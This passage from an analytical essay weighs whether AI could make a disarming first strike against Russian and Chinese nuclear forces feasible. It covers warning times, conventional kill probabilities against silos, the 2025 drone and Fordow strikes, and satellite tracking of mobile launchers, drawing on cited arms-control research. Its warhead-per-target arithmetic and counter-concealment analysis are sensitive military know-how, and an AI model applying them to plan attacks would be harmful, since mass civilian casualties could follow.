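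Pimpale goes further and estimates that future weapons with errors of a few metres could reduce the deaths from a full counterforce strike from millions to tens of thousands. The Korean simulation is weak evidence for this estimate because it involved only five sites. Russia and China have 469 silos between them, along with launcher garrisons, submarine bases and command posts, some of them close to towns.

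A low-casualty strike would also be hard to carry out quickly. Lieber and Press think the B61-12 could reach the required accuracy, but it is a guided bomb that an aircraft has to carry to the target. Hundreds of bombers and fighters flying deep into Russia would give its leaders far more warning than missiles would. To strike silos quickly and with little fallout, the attacker would need a missile warhead with a tiny yield and an error of 10 to 15 metres. If AI made such a warhead possible, that might weaken the nuclear taboo, but it would not shorten the missile's flight time.

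### Minutes of warning

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine close to the coast could strike much sooner by firing on a depressed trajectory, a low path that shortens the flight. Pimpale estimates that such a missile could reach coastal targets in less than five minutes. For inland targets, he estimates in one essay that missiles could cover 3,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, but in a later article he puts the distance at 2,000 kilometres. The westernmost Chinese silos are more than 2,000 kilometres from the sea.

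During those minutes the victim has to detect the launch, pass the evidence to its leaders, decide what it means, send the launch order, carry it out, and get its missiles far enough away to escape the explosions. The Chinese warning system, by the American estimate, can alert a command centre within about four minutes. Lieber and Press, in a 2006 study of a strike on Russia that Pimpale summarises, assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to absorb the news and respond. A rough budget from these figures looks like this:

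| | Long-range missile from the attacker's territory | Submarine missile, inland target | Submarine missile, coastal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | under 5 minutes |
| Left after a 4-minute alert | 26 minutes | 6 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Left after 15 more minutes to decide | 11 minutes | none | none |

By this estimate, leaders could respond in time to an attack launched entirely from the other side's territory, but not to one from submarines near their coast. The 15 minutes are the least certain part of the estimate. A government that expected an attack could prepare its decision in advance, and if it had only a few minutes, it could accept a higher risk of launching by mistake.

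The risk of responding to a false warning is serious. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser heard in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way, and was about a minute from calling the president when he learned it was a false alarm. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet warning satellite to report a launch.

The published record does not settle whether any of the three powers would launch on warning. A 1981 American directive says the United States will not rely on launching irrevocably on warning, but that Soviet planners should face "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to "confirm that we are under nuclear attack with actual detonations before retaliating", and Pimpale thinks this is probably still the case. The debate over alert levels continues. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*,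 published in War on the Rocks as a reply to Montoya and Kemp, defends keeping the silo missiles on their current alert.

Russia, by contrast, seems to be moving towards launching on warning. During the Cold War, Pimpale writes, Soviet planners relied more on riding out an attack and retaliating afterwards, partly because their radars were too close to home to confirm a satellite warning in time. They built a system called Perimeter that could transfer launch authority to a bunker if the leaders stopped answering. Russia's revised 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable information that a massive air and space attack has been launched and is crossing the border. Russia has six of a planned ten new warning satellites and a full ring of modern radars, but Pimpale doubts that anyone outside Russia knows whether its forces would act on a warning alone.

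China has historically promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but a Chinese military document describes launching after China has confirmed that enemy missiles are on the way and before they explode. This approach, known as launch on warning, would suit the new silos, which would be hard to protect otherwise, but it could save only the missiles already loaded and armed.

### Why the strike must land everywhere at once

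Pimpale suspects that all three governments would probably wait for at least one explosion before retaliating in full. That helps an attacker only if the other explosions follow almost immediately, because the first would remove most of the doubt delaying a decision, and silo missiles can launch within minutes of an order. Warheads would have to reach all 126 of Russia's silos, which are spread over a vast territory, as well as the command posts and launcher garrisons, within a few minutes of each other.

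An attacker cannot easily combine fast and slow weapons in a surprise strike on silos. If the United States fired its submarine and land-based missiles at the same moment, the land-based ones would arrive about 20 minutes after the submarine ones. To make them arrive together, it would have to fire the land-based missiles 20 minutes earlier, and Russian satellites would see them. In the 2006 plan, submarine missiles, cruise missiles and bombers hit the silos first, and land-based missiles follow a few minutes later. Pimpale thinks better Russian air defences now rule out the bombers.

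A strike using only submarines would have little margin. The United States has roughly 80 deployed warheads on each of its 12 armed boats, so the eight to ten on patrol carry perhaps 650 to 800. Three warheads for every Russian silo would take 378. Two for every Chinese silo would take 686, leaving few or none for launchers, bombers and bases. The boats would also have to move close to the coast, where they are easier to detect, and some would have to come from another ocean. The 2006 plan would put more submarines at sea by keeping some on patrol for longer while their replacements sailed on schedule. It called for 2,890 warheads on 799 aim points to hit all of Russia's fixed targets. The United States now has only 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, though greater accuracy may have reduced the number needed.

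Killing the leaders first could delay the response. Pimpale estimates that transferring authority to a backup would probably take more than half an hour. But the attacker could not be sure of that delay, and Perimeter exists for the case where the leaders have been killed. Hiding nuclear weapons in orbit could reduce warning time to almost nothing, but it would violate the Outer Space Treaty and be disastrous if anyone discovered it early.

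### Where AI would help

Better guidance from AI would add little to large warheads, since the best ones already hit almost every time they arrive. It could matter a great deal for very small warheads, as the fallout calculations show. Engineers could also use AI to find the faults that make missiles fail. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, raising reliability from 80% to 90% would cut the expected number of surviving silos from eight to two. Engineers would still need test flights to confirm the improvement.

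AI may help more with targeting. A system that tracked trucks, cranes and security patrols around China's silo fields for years might reveal which silos were loaded, though China could stage false deliveries. Planning software could also assign silos to submarines and sequence the strikes so that the warheads arrive together without destroying one another. Much of this is ordinary computing, and the United States could already retarget its land-based missiles within minutes in the 1990s.

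A lead in AI does not shorten a missile's flight by much or quickly put more submarines near an enemy's coast. Pimpale regards overcoming launch on warning as the part of a first strike that depends least on AI, because the fast, stealthy weapons already exist. He makes an exception for cyber interference with the warning system. The victim can also use AI, perhaps to check an alarm against many sensors and give its leaders a few more minutes to decide. Or it can adopt a policy of launching sooner, which costs little money but makes an accidental war more likely. Either way, some missiles would probably escape, and the attacker would have to intercept them.

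## Non-nuclear strikes on silos, bombers and buried sites

By using conventional weapons, an attacker could avoid fallout and leave the nuclear taboo intact. The victim's leaders would also face a harder decision, because to retaliate they would have to use nuclear weapons first, against an enemy that still had all of its own. Russian officials have worried about such an attack for years. In armscontrol.ru's *Strategic Conventional Weapons and Stability*, the analyst Eugene Miasnikov describes the scenario he thinks they have in mind. Accurate conventional weapons would destroy most of Russia's missiles before launch, and missile defences, which could not stop a full salvo, might stop the few that were left.

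Conventional warheads are far less powerful than nuclear ones. A Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, carries explosive equivalent to about 0.7 tonnes of TNT. A 455-kiloton nuclear warhead is more than 600,000 times as powerful and can destroy a silo from 200 metres away, whereas a conventional warhead has to hit the silo door or come within metres of it.

### Hitting the door, or the ground beside it

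Suppose a missile must hit a silo directly to destroy it. If the silo is six metres across, the lethal radius is three metres. A missile with a CEP of three metres, about the accuracy the US government has disclosed for its best weapons, then has a 50% chance of hitting. The chance of at least one hit is 75% with two missiles and 97% with five. Even a direct hit might fail if soil, extra shielding or a cage of wires slowed the missile before it pierced the door.

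Ryan Snyder, co-author of one of the critiques of Lieber and Press, thinks a near miss would usually be enough to destroy a missile in its silo. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder 2024) starts from how a nuclear explosion does this. The blast shoves the ground and the silo sideways. Springs or similar devices protect the missile, but if the shove is too violent, the missile breaks against its own support cage. A conventional warhead that burrows into the ground beside the silo before exploding could shove the wall in much the same way.

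The design of real shock protection is secret, so Snyder used nuclear explosions as a benchmark. He calculated how violently the ground would move, averaged along the depth of the silo, in a nuclear blast just strong enough to destroy the missile, and then how close a conventional explosion would have to be to produce the same average. By this measure, a Tomahawk exploding seven metres underground could destroy a missile in a silo hardened to 1,500 psi if it were within six metres of the silo wall. The JASSM, a stealthy air-launched cruise missile with about a quarter as much explosive, would have to be within three metres. Measured from the centre of the silo, the lethal radii are 8.9 metres for the Tomahawk and 5.7 metres for the JASSM.

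These distances matter most when accuracy deteriorates. Zhao (2011), in *Conventional Counterforce Strike*, assumed that jamming the signals from GPS navigation satellites would make most guided weapons about five times less accurate. That gives the JASSM a CEP of about 12 metres and the Tomahawk one of 25. Putting Snyder's radii into the kill-probability formula produces these chances per missile:

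| CEP | Only a direct hit works (3 m) | JASSM (5.7 m) | Tomahawk (8.9 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 79% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 3 m | 50% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 6 m | 16% | 47% | 78% |
| 12 m | 4% | 15% | 32% |
| 25 m | 1% | 4% | 8% |

With a CEP of three metres, both missiles would be about as likely to destroy a silo as American nuclear missiles, provided they arrive and burrow as designed. Snyder's model treats the silo's shock protection as a simple spring, and he would like a detailed computer simulation to confirm it. A conventional explosion pushes for a much shorter time than a nuclear one, so the silo might not reach the speed the model assumes, though Snyder thinks that unlikely. He also takes 1,500 psi as the likely maximum hardness of Russian and Chinese silos, half what Lieber and Press assumed. Both missiles' kill radii would be smaller against harder silos.

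### Getting the weapons there

Cruise missiles are the strongest candidates because the United States already has thousands of them. Tomahawks fly at roughly 900 kilometres an hour and take nearly two hours to cover their 1,600-kilometre range. The longer-range version of the JASSM covers 1,000 kilometres in a little over an hour. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, says that cargo aircraft could release cruise missiles from pallets, so the attacker would not depend on bombers alone.

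Distance makes China's silos hard to strike. A Tomahawk fired from a ship could not reach the westernmost silos, and an aircraft carrying JASSMs would have to fly at least 1,000 kilometres inland from the coast before releasing them. Snyder thinks both missiles could reach Russian and Chinese silos from plausible launch points in Europe, Asia and the surrounding waters. For western China, those points would have to include a neighbouring country's territory or airspace.

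"Masters of the Air", by two British researchers, makes the bolder claim that the United States and its allies have enough conventional weapons to neutralise every Russian and Chinese nuclear launch site in about two hours. Matt Shoemaker, a former American intelligence officer, told Straight Arrow News that this would require "extraordinary evidence" (*US could eliminate Russia and China's nuclear capabilities in 2 hours*). A Tomahawk takes about two hours to fly its full range, but moving the ships and aircraft into position would take much longer, and Russia and China would be watching.

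Hypersonic weapons would cut the flight time. In a boost-glide weapon, a rocket accelerates a vehicle that then glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound, covering 2,000 kilometres in 20 minutes or less. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, finds that if American versions reach their design accuracy, they would be about as effective against silos as nuclear ballistic missiles. Snyder, however, argues that a hypersonic weapon carrying less explosive than a cruise missile would have to hit the silo itself to be as deadly. High speed also makes accuracy harder to achieve. Zhao explains that above 4.6 kilometres per second, a cloud of electrically charged gas forms around the vehicle and can block the GPS signal, so the vehicle has to slow down before reaching its target. The plans he reviewed aimed for a CEP of three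 to five metres.

Few hypersonic weapons exist so far, and one US Army battery has only eight missiles ready to fire. Satellites can also see a missile's launch, but not what kind of warhead it carries. The US Congress refused to pay for a plan to put conventional warheads on submarine-launched Trident missiles, partly because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. Sanchez adds that the United States never counted gliders towards New START's limits, although this matters less now that the treaty has expired.

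Penetrating bombs are accurate and powerful, but most guided bombs glide no more than about 40 kilometres, so aircraft must fly almost to the target. Only the B-2 stealth bomber normally carries the 13.6-tonne Massive Ordnance Penetrator, the largest of these bombs, and each B-2 carries two. A fleet of 19 B-2s could drop 38 in one mission, far fewer than China's 343 silos.

### Bombers on the ground

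Small drones launched from nearby arrive within minutes and can pick out a fuel tank on a particular aircraft, but they carry only a few kilograms of explosive, far too little to break through a silo door that may weigh 100 tonnes. A drone waiting overhead might hit a missile as it left the silo, though no government has publicly tested the idea. Parked bombers are much easier to destroy. Zhao judged bombers to be by far the most exposed part of China's regional nuclear forces, because they had no hardened shelters and an attacker could also wreck their runways.

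On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed how exposed such aircraft can be by striking four Russian air bases with small drones. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled 117 drones into Russia under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries. The lorries parked near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out to hit the aircraft. Russia's long-range air defences were of little use against drones that took off a few kilometres away. The operation took about 18 months to prepare.

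Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10, which would mean one aircraft destroyed for every 12 drones. A Russian deputy foreign minister said the aircraft were damaged and Russia would repair them. Kristensen and colleagues counted seven bombers destroyed, roughly a tenth of Russia's strategic bomber fleet. The counts differ partly because Ukraine's total included radar planes and medium-range bombers. Drone video also ends at impact, so it cannot show whether a plane will fly again.

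The attack did little to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, which depends on missiles. But it showed that a much weaker state can get weapons past a nuclear power's air defences if it has more than a year to prepare in secret and the targets are in the open.

### Tunnels and the Fordow test

China also hides missiles under mountains. Chinese press reports describe more than 5,000 kilometres of tunnels, known as the "Underground Great Wall", some beneath hundreds of metres of granite. Zhao calculated whether conventional weapons could reach them. A steel penetrator can enter reinforced concrete to about four times its own length, so a typical 2.4-metre warhead stops after about ten metres. The explosion then destroys tunnels within another 14 to 36 metres, depending on the bomb. Penetrators that survived three times today's impact speed might go 30 metres deep, still too shallow to destroy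 the deepest tunnels.

Zhao probably overestimates the bombs' destructive range. By his account, it takes about ten kilotons to destroy a tunnel 60 metres below the explosion in granite. If the destructive range shrinks with the cube root of the yield, as he assumes, the Massive Ordnance Penetrator could destroy tunnels only about five metres beyond its explosion, instead of 36. This strengthens his conclusion that most of China's regional nuclear missiles would survive a conventional attack, and that the weapons the United States was then planning would not change this much. However, the force he studied predates China's large silo fields, and a missile in a silo cannot retreat into a tunnel.

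The United States first used the Massive Ordnance Penetrator in combat on 22 June 2025. Seven B-2s flew for 18 hours from Missouri and dropped 14 of the bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Twelve fell on Fordow, where Iran had built a uranium enrichment plant under some 80 to 90 metres of rock. The other two fell on the enrichment plant at Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawks at a third site, Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews had aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts at Fordow, and that one officer had been studying the site for 15 years. According to CNN, he told senators that the military had not used the bombs on Isfahan's tunnels because the tunnels were too deep.

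President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. In an early assessment that leaked within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, with low confidence, that they had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The director of the CIA said the damage would take years to repair, and the Pentagon later put the setback at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months, and his inspectors could not say where Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone.

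Conditions favoured the attacker when the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel had spent nine days destroying Iranian air defences, the sites could not move, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American agencies still disagreed weeks later about how much damage the strikes had done, whereas an attacker trying to disarm Russia or China would need to know reliably within minutes whether its strikes had worked.

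An attacker might not need to destroy underground weapons if it can trap them there. In lecture slides on conventional counterforce, Plesch (2024) asks whether the United States needs to destroy a silo when it could block the exit with a shock through the ground. Zhao considers the same approach for tunnels, since the entrances are much weaker than the rock above. But Chinese reports describe many entrances with dummy targets around them, and crews would eventually dig out the blocked entrances. An attacker would also have to know where every entrance is. Zhao points to Iraq, where American forces missed a large share of the weapons facilities in 1991 and in 2003 searched many suspected sites that turned out to be inactive or unrelated to weapons.

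### Time to notice and respond

Slow weapons can still arrive together if the attacker launches them at different times, but keeping them all secret on the way is difficult. Sending two cruise missiles at each Chinese silo would take 686 missiles, each flying over land for an hour or more. If each has a 1% chance of being spotted and recognised, independently of the others, the chance that all escape notice is about one in 1,000. Even if each has only a 0.1% chance of being spotted and recognised, the chance that all escape notice is about 50%.

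Leaders who spotted one missile would not know that hundreds were coming, and they might hesitate to start a nuclear war over it. But they would have far more time than in a nuclear strike, perhaps enough to send launchers out of their garrisons and submarines to sea. If the campaign lasted days, like Israel's against Iran, the victim would have many chances to launch. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* warns of "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure on leaders who think that conventional strikes could wear down their nuclear forces, and they could feel this pressure even if they were wrong.

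The defender can also make each silo more expensive to attack. Suppose air defences shoot down 30% of the missiles and each one that gets through has a 95% chance of destroying its silo. China's 343 silos would then need a lot of missiles:

| Missiles per silo | Total missiles | Expected surviving silos |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 686 | 38 |
| 4 | 1,372 | 4 |
| 6 | 2,058 | 0.5 |

Guns and short-range interceptors suit silo defence because they need to protect only a small area, and silos three kilometres apart can share them. Hardening helps against smaller warheads. Against American silos, which are narrower and rated by Snyder at 2,000 psi, the chance that a JASSM with a three-metre CEP succeeds falls from 92% to 74%. Empty silos and decoys still absorb missiles, but they protect less well than they do against a nuclear attack, because the attacker can buy more conventional missiles without using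 up its nuclear warheads. Pimpale thinks defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but that an attacker with better AI would adapt faster.

### Entanglement

A conventional attack might also start a nuclear war that nobody intended. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that nuclear and non-nuclear forces increasingly depend on the same satellites, radars and communication links, and that conventional weapons can now threaten these systems. One danger he identifies is "misinterpreted warning", in which a state attacks such a system for conventional reasons and the victim concludes that a nuclear strike is coming. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. China might attack them during a war over Taiwan to help its conventional missiles get past regional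 defences, and Washington might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack.

The other danger is the "damage-limitation window", which can arise even without a misunderstanding. The United States could correctly judge that China's aims were conventional and still worry that, without the satellites, it would be less able to limit the damage if the war later became nuclear. It might then feel pressure to strike China's nuclear forces while it still could. The same reasoning applies to American strikes on Russian or Chinese systems. Zhao adds that China might disperse its surviving missiles for safety after a limited American strike, and that the United States might attack again because it mistook this for preparation to retaliate.

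Some analysts see less danger. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that states have attacked systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that entanglement may deter attacks, because leaders might consider them too risky. Ukraine's strikes on Russia lend this some support. Ukraine damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and hit nuclear-capable bombers a year later, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But neither attack came close to disarming Russia, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up. Russia would be right to see a real attempt to disarm it as an attack on its deterrent, whatever the warheads contained, and its doctrine allows a nuclear response to such an attack.

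### What AI would change

AI's most obvious contribution would be cheaper missiles. If it cut the price of a cruise missile tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts for military hardware in general, an attacker could easily afford six for every silo in Russia and China. But 2,814 missiles are harder to hide than 686, so an attacker that relies on numbers to overcome air defences is more likely to be detected early, even if the missiles are cheap.

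AI could also help a weapon find its target when the defender jams GPS. A missile that compares what its camera sees with stored images does not need satellites, and silos never move, so the attacker can collect the images years ahead. Tomahawks and JASSMs already use versions of this method, so Zhao's figures may understate how accurate missiles would be under jamming, and the further gain from AI may be modest. The defender can use smoke or change how the site looks. Drones gain more from AI, because jamming can cut the radio link to their pilots. According to Ukrainian accounts of the June 2025 attack, some drones that lost their signal switched to AI and continued along a planned route.

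Software is well suited to coordinating the attack. An AI system could time hundreds of launches from ships and aircraft so that the missiles arrived together, and reroute those in flight when a radar switched on. It could also reassign missiles to replace any that failed, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

Damage assessment would remain difficult. AI can compare images of a silo field within seconds of an attack, much faster than human analysts, and would easily recognise a destroyed door. But if Snyder is right, a near miss can break the missile inside while leaving the door intact, and no picture taken from above can show whether that happened. The attacker would have to hit every doubtful silo again or wait to see which ones fired. With mobile launchers, the difficulty is finding them before the strike. Most of the guided weapons in Zhao's study had a better than 70% chance of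 wrecking a missile truck in the open with one shot, as long as the attacker knew where it was.

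## Finding mobile missile launchers

A weapon that lands near a mobile launcher will usually wreck it, so the launcher's survival depends on the attacker not knowing where it is. Of the three largest nuclear powers, only Russia and China rely on mobile land-based launchers, so China would not need to find any in a strike on the United States.

### In the garage and on the road

In peacetime both countries keep most of their launchers in garrison. Russia groups its launchers in about 22 regiments of nine, so a strike that caught them all in garrison would need far fewer warheads for them than for Russia's silos. Pimpale concludes that finding the launchers of an unsuspecting enemy is trivial. Tracking matters only if the launchers have already dispersed in a crisis, or if their owner keeps them dispersed all the time, which he expects a state to do if it came to doubt that its submarines were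 safe. Even in peacetime, some crews are probably out training. If a tenth of Russia's launchers were away, a strike on the garrisons would miss about 20.

When the alert level rises, launcher crews drive out of their bases. They move in short bursts, often at night or under heavy cloud, and wait under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, as Lalwani described on 80,000 Hours. Many patrol routes run through mountains, which block the view of radar satellites because the satellites look from the side.

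*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out that satellites too sparse to follow a launcher on the road could still show crews preparing to leave, and that an attacker who expected war might then want to strike before they left. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, warns that researchers have studied few of the ways mobile missiles affect a crisis, even as all three powers sharply increase their spending on finding them.

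### The search arithmetic

Suppose a satellite sees a launcher, and the crew then drives off at speed $v$ in an unknown direction. After a time $t$ the launcher may be anywhere within a distance $vt$, so the area the attacker has to cover is

$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

Doubling the delay quadruples the area where the launcher could be. If the crew has to stay on a single road, the stretch to cover is $2vt$ long, where $v$ is the launcher's speed and $t$ is the delay, so it grows only in proportion to the delay.

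The table below assumes a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour and a warhead that destroys any launcher within three kilometres, roughly the distance at which a 100-kiloton airburst produces a blast pressure of 5 psi.

| Delay | Where such a delay comes from | Distance driven | Area | Warheads, open country | Warheads, one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | average wait for a picture from 21 large radar satellites, proposed in 2007 | 6 km | 107 km² | 4 | 2 |
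| 10 minutes | flight of a submarine missile to an inland target | 8 km | 218 km² | 8 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | gap between today's radar satellites, or flight of a long-range missile | 25 km | 1,960 km² | 70 | 9 |
| 48 minutes | planned commercial cameras, 30 passes a day | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 180 | 14 |
| 4 hours | today's version, six passes a day | 200 km | 125,700 km² | 4,400 | 67 |

The open-country figures are a little low because circles must overlap to cover an area. They are too high wherever forest or swamp keeps a heavy truck on the roads. Fetter and Sankaran, who cite Glaser and Fetter (2016), reach similar numbers. They estimate that an attacker whose missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive needs several to a dozen warheads per launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the crew can choose among roads or leave them.

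If the United States needed a dozen warheads for each mobile launcher, it would need 2,376 for Russia's 198 launchers, more than the 1,770 it has on missiles and at bomber bases. China's 132 launchers would require 1,584, leaving fewer than 200 for China's 343 silos.

The delay in striking a mobile launcher consists of the wait for a satellite, the time to recognise the launcher in the data, the time to decide, and the weapon's flight time. AI could cut recognition from hours to seconds and shorten the decision, but it would not shorten the flight, during which the launcher can move. Even an attacker who knew the position of every Chinese launcher at the moment of firing would need about 400 submarine warheads if each launcher kept to one road, and more than 1,000 if launchers could cross open country. American submarines on patrol carry perhaps 650 to 800 warheads.

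Correcting the aim in flight would mostly solve this problem. Fetter and Sankaran write that the United States has never let its nuclear missiles receive instructions after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the link or divert the warhead. Today's warheads also cannot steer once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch, although the United States put a steerable warhead on its Pershing II missile in the 1980s. An attacker with better AI might avoid the need for a radio link by adding a sensor and software that recognised the launcher during the final descent, but the system would have to work at many times the speed of sound on its first real use.

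### Watching the roads

Radar satellites matter most because they work at night and through cloud. They can image the ground in detail, which works best for parked vehicles, or detect moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of their echoes. The satellite's own speed makes that change hard to isolate, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected passenger cars moving at only eight kilometres an hour. A launcher crew can counter both methods by stopping when a moving-target radar is overhead and hiding under cover when an imaging radar is. AI can make this harder by directing one satellite to take a detailed image of whatever another has just detected, and by processing the data on board.

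Cameras in orbit need daylight and fairly clear skies, which Fetter and Sankaran estimate occur together about 30% of the time over land. Based on 2021 weather, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at once for only 64 hours that year. Pimpale responds that an attacker can wait for the right hour. Sixty-four hours a year is plenty for an attack on four bases, but a force scattered across Russia would be visible all at once far less often, and its crews could also use weather forecasts to predict when that would happen.

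Aircraft and drones can get closer to launchers than satellites can. JSTARS, a retired American radar plane, could tell tanks from trucks. But an attacker cannot fly such aircraft over Russia or China in peacetime, and in war Pimpale thinks it would need dozens of high-flying drones, most of them slow, against strong air defences. Satellites can also locate radio transmitters by comparing signals, but this helps only if launchers or command vehicles transmit in a recognisable way. Crews can use land lines or very short bursts instead. An attacker could also collect dashcam footage from civilian cars, either from social media or by hacking, but only AI could sort through millions of such clips in time.

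Agents could plant ground sensors disguised as rocks along the launchers' patrol routes. The sensors would work even where nets hid the launchers from satellites, but if the launchers' owner found one, it would probably search the whole route.

Half-hour gaps between radar passes mean that surveillance is not yet close enough to real time for an attacker's needs. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* nevertheless describes radar, cameras and AI as together already providing almost real-time surveillance of the globe.

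### Telling a launcher from a truck

China displays its launchers in parades, so other states have plenty of material for training recognition software. The difficulty is that ordinary trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose a country has 300,000 heavy trucks on its roads and 198 launchers, and the software recognises 99% of launchers but mistakes one ordinary truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would find 196 launchers, miss two, and wrongly flag 300 trucks.

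Looking again from another angle would remove many of the false alarms. Software could remove many more by tracing thousands of vehicles back at once to see whether each came out of a garrison. Repeated looks help much less if the owner has built the launcher to resemble a truck, because each look produces the same mistake. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile and launcher that would fit inside a vehicle that looked just like a common articulated truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think no satellite picture could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks.

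### How many satellites would it take?

Lieber and Press's test case was North Korea, a small country with few good roads. They estimated that drones circling outside its airspace could watch only part of the road network, because hills block their view, while stealthy drones flying inside could see nearly all of it. They concluded from this, and from the frequent passes of radar satellites, that remote sensing has made concealment harder.

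A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that finding mobile launchers is harder than some assume, because an attacker has to follow an entire force for days or weeks, in all weather, and not just spot one vehicle. Even a constellation of 21 radar satellites leaves significant gaps in coverage. Crews can calculate when satellites will pass, drive during the gaps and hide when satellites are overhead. Once the attacker loses a launcher, it stays lost for as long as it can hide. A crew that drove through six ten-minute gaps in a day could end up 50 kilometres from where it started, somewhere in an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres.

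The most detailed public modelling is in *Hide and Seek*, nuclear scientist Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed constellations of radar satellites and simulated many random cases to see how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about the launchers' locations would grow between detections, and had the attacker cover the area where they could be with warheads. He found that tracking would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it.

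Cost has long been the main obstacle to tracking mobile missiles with radar satellites. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would take 88 satellites. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, while one more large satellite would cost about $1 billion. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each small satellite searches only about a hundredth as much ground, so it would take 100 of them, costing $500 million to $1 billion, to match one large one. That would save at most half the cost per square kilometre, and possibly nothing. The main advantage of small satellites is that 100 of them pass overhead far more often than one large one.

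Pimpale thinks a government could build a satellite constellation for continuous tracking today, without a lead in AI. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a moving-target system in 2028, with persistent coverage as a goal, and he expects China to follow on a similar schedule. If AI also made military hardware ten times cheaper, as he forecasts, MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars would fall to a few tens of billions, which either country could afford.

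For decades, China had launchers and silos that might not have survived a first strike. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every case, and concluded that Beijing's standard for effective deterrence must be very low. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he called this reliance on "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping the other side from being confident that it could destroy every weapon. The summary of his 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, adds that China put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival, and that the United States is highly unlikely to push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level. If Wu is right,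 China has considerable room to make its launchers harder to destroy by operating them differently.

### What the hider can do

The cheapest defence is to cover roads with wire mesh fine enough to block radar, like the screen in a microwave oven's door, and add a layer of cloth to block cameras. Both armies in Ukraine have hung nets over roads to stop drones. Pimpale estimates that a state could put up tunnels of this netting within weeks or months. An attacker might respond with satellites that use lasers to detect engine exhaust leaking through the mesh. Similar satellites already measure methane, but finding one truck's exhaust would take much more sensitive instruments. The owner could then seal the tunnels or switch to electric vehicles. At that stage the launchers would need a network of fixed, expensive shelters like those the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile.

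Pimpale suggests a few hundred miles of tunnel on remote government land, which is far too little if the launchers stay inside. If each warhead covers six kilometres of road, about 83 would destroy everything in 500 kilometres of tunnel. To make the attacker use a dozen warheads per launcher, China would need some 9,500 kilometres of tunnel. Short tunnels would be more useful for escaping tracking, because a launcher could go in while a satellite was watching and come out later among other trucks.

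Decoys make the attacker use as many warheads on a fake launcher as on a real one, but decoys also need crews and fuel. Jammers can drown out a radar with noise, but they reveal their own position, so the defender would need dummy jammers as well. The attacker can also bluff, and Pimpale suggests launching dummy radar satellites so that launcher crews have to take cover more often.

In a war, the state hiding the launchers could also attack the satellites. Burdette (2025) reports the conventional wisdom that the attacker has an overwhelming advantage in space. Fetter and Sankaran disagree in the case of a constellation of thousands of cheap satellites that can be replaced 60 at a time. But the conventional view is probably right for 50 large radar satellites, since losing a few would reopen the gaps in coverage that launcher crews need.

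MacDonald (2023) has since argued, according to the summary of the talk *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, that crews can make mobile missiles survivable today with simple changes in how they operate, and that technical countermeasures can keep them survivable into the near future. Pimpale accepts most of the same countermeasures but ranks launcher detection as the part of a first strike most likely to succeed technically, because he thinks an attacker could strike before the owner had put the countermeasures in place. A constellation takes years to launch and nets take months to hang, so an attacker would get that window mainly by concealing what its satellites could do. Pimpale's suggestion for detecting submarines, secretly adding radar to communications satellites, would apply to launchers too, but their owner could listen for the radar's transmissions.

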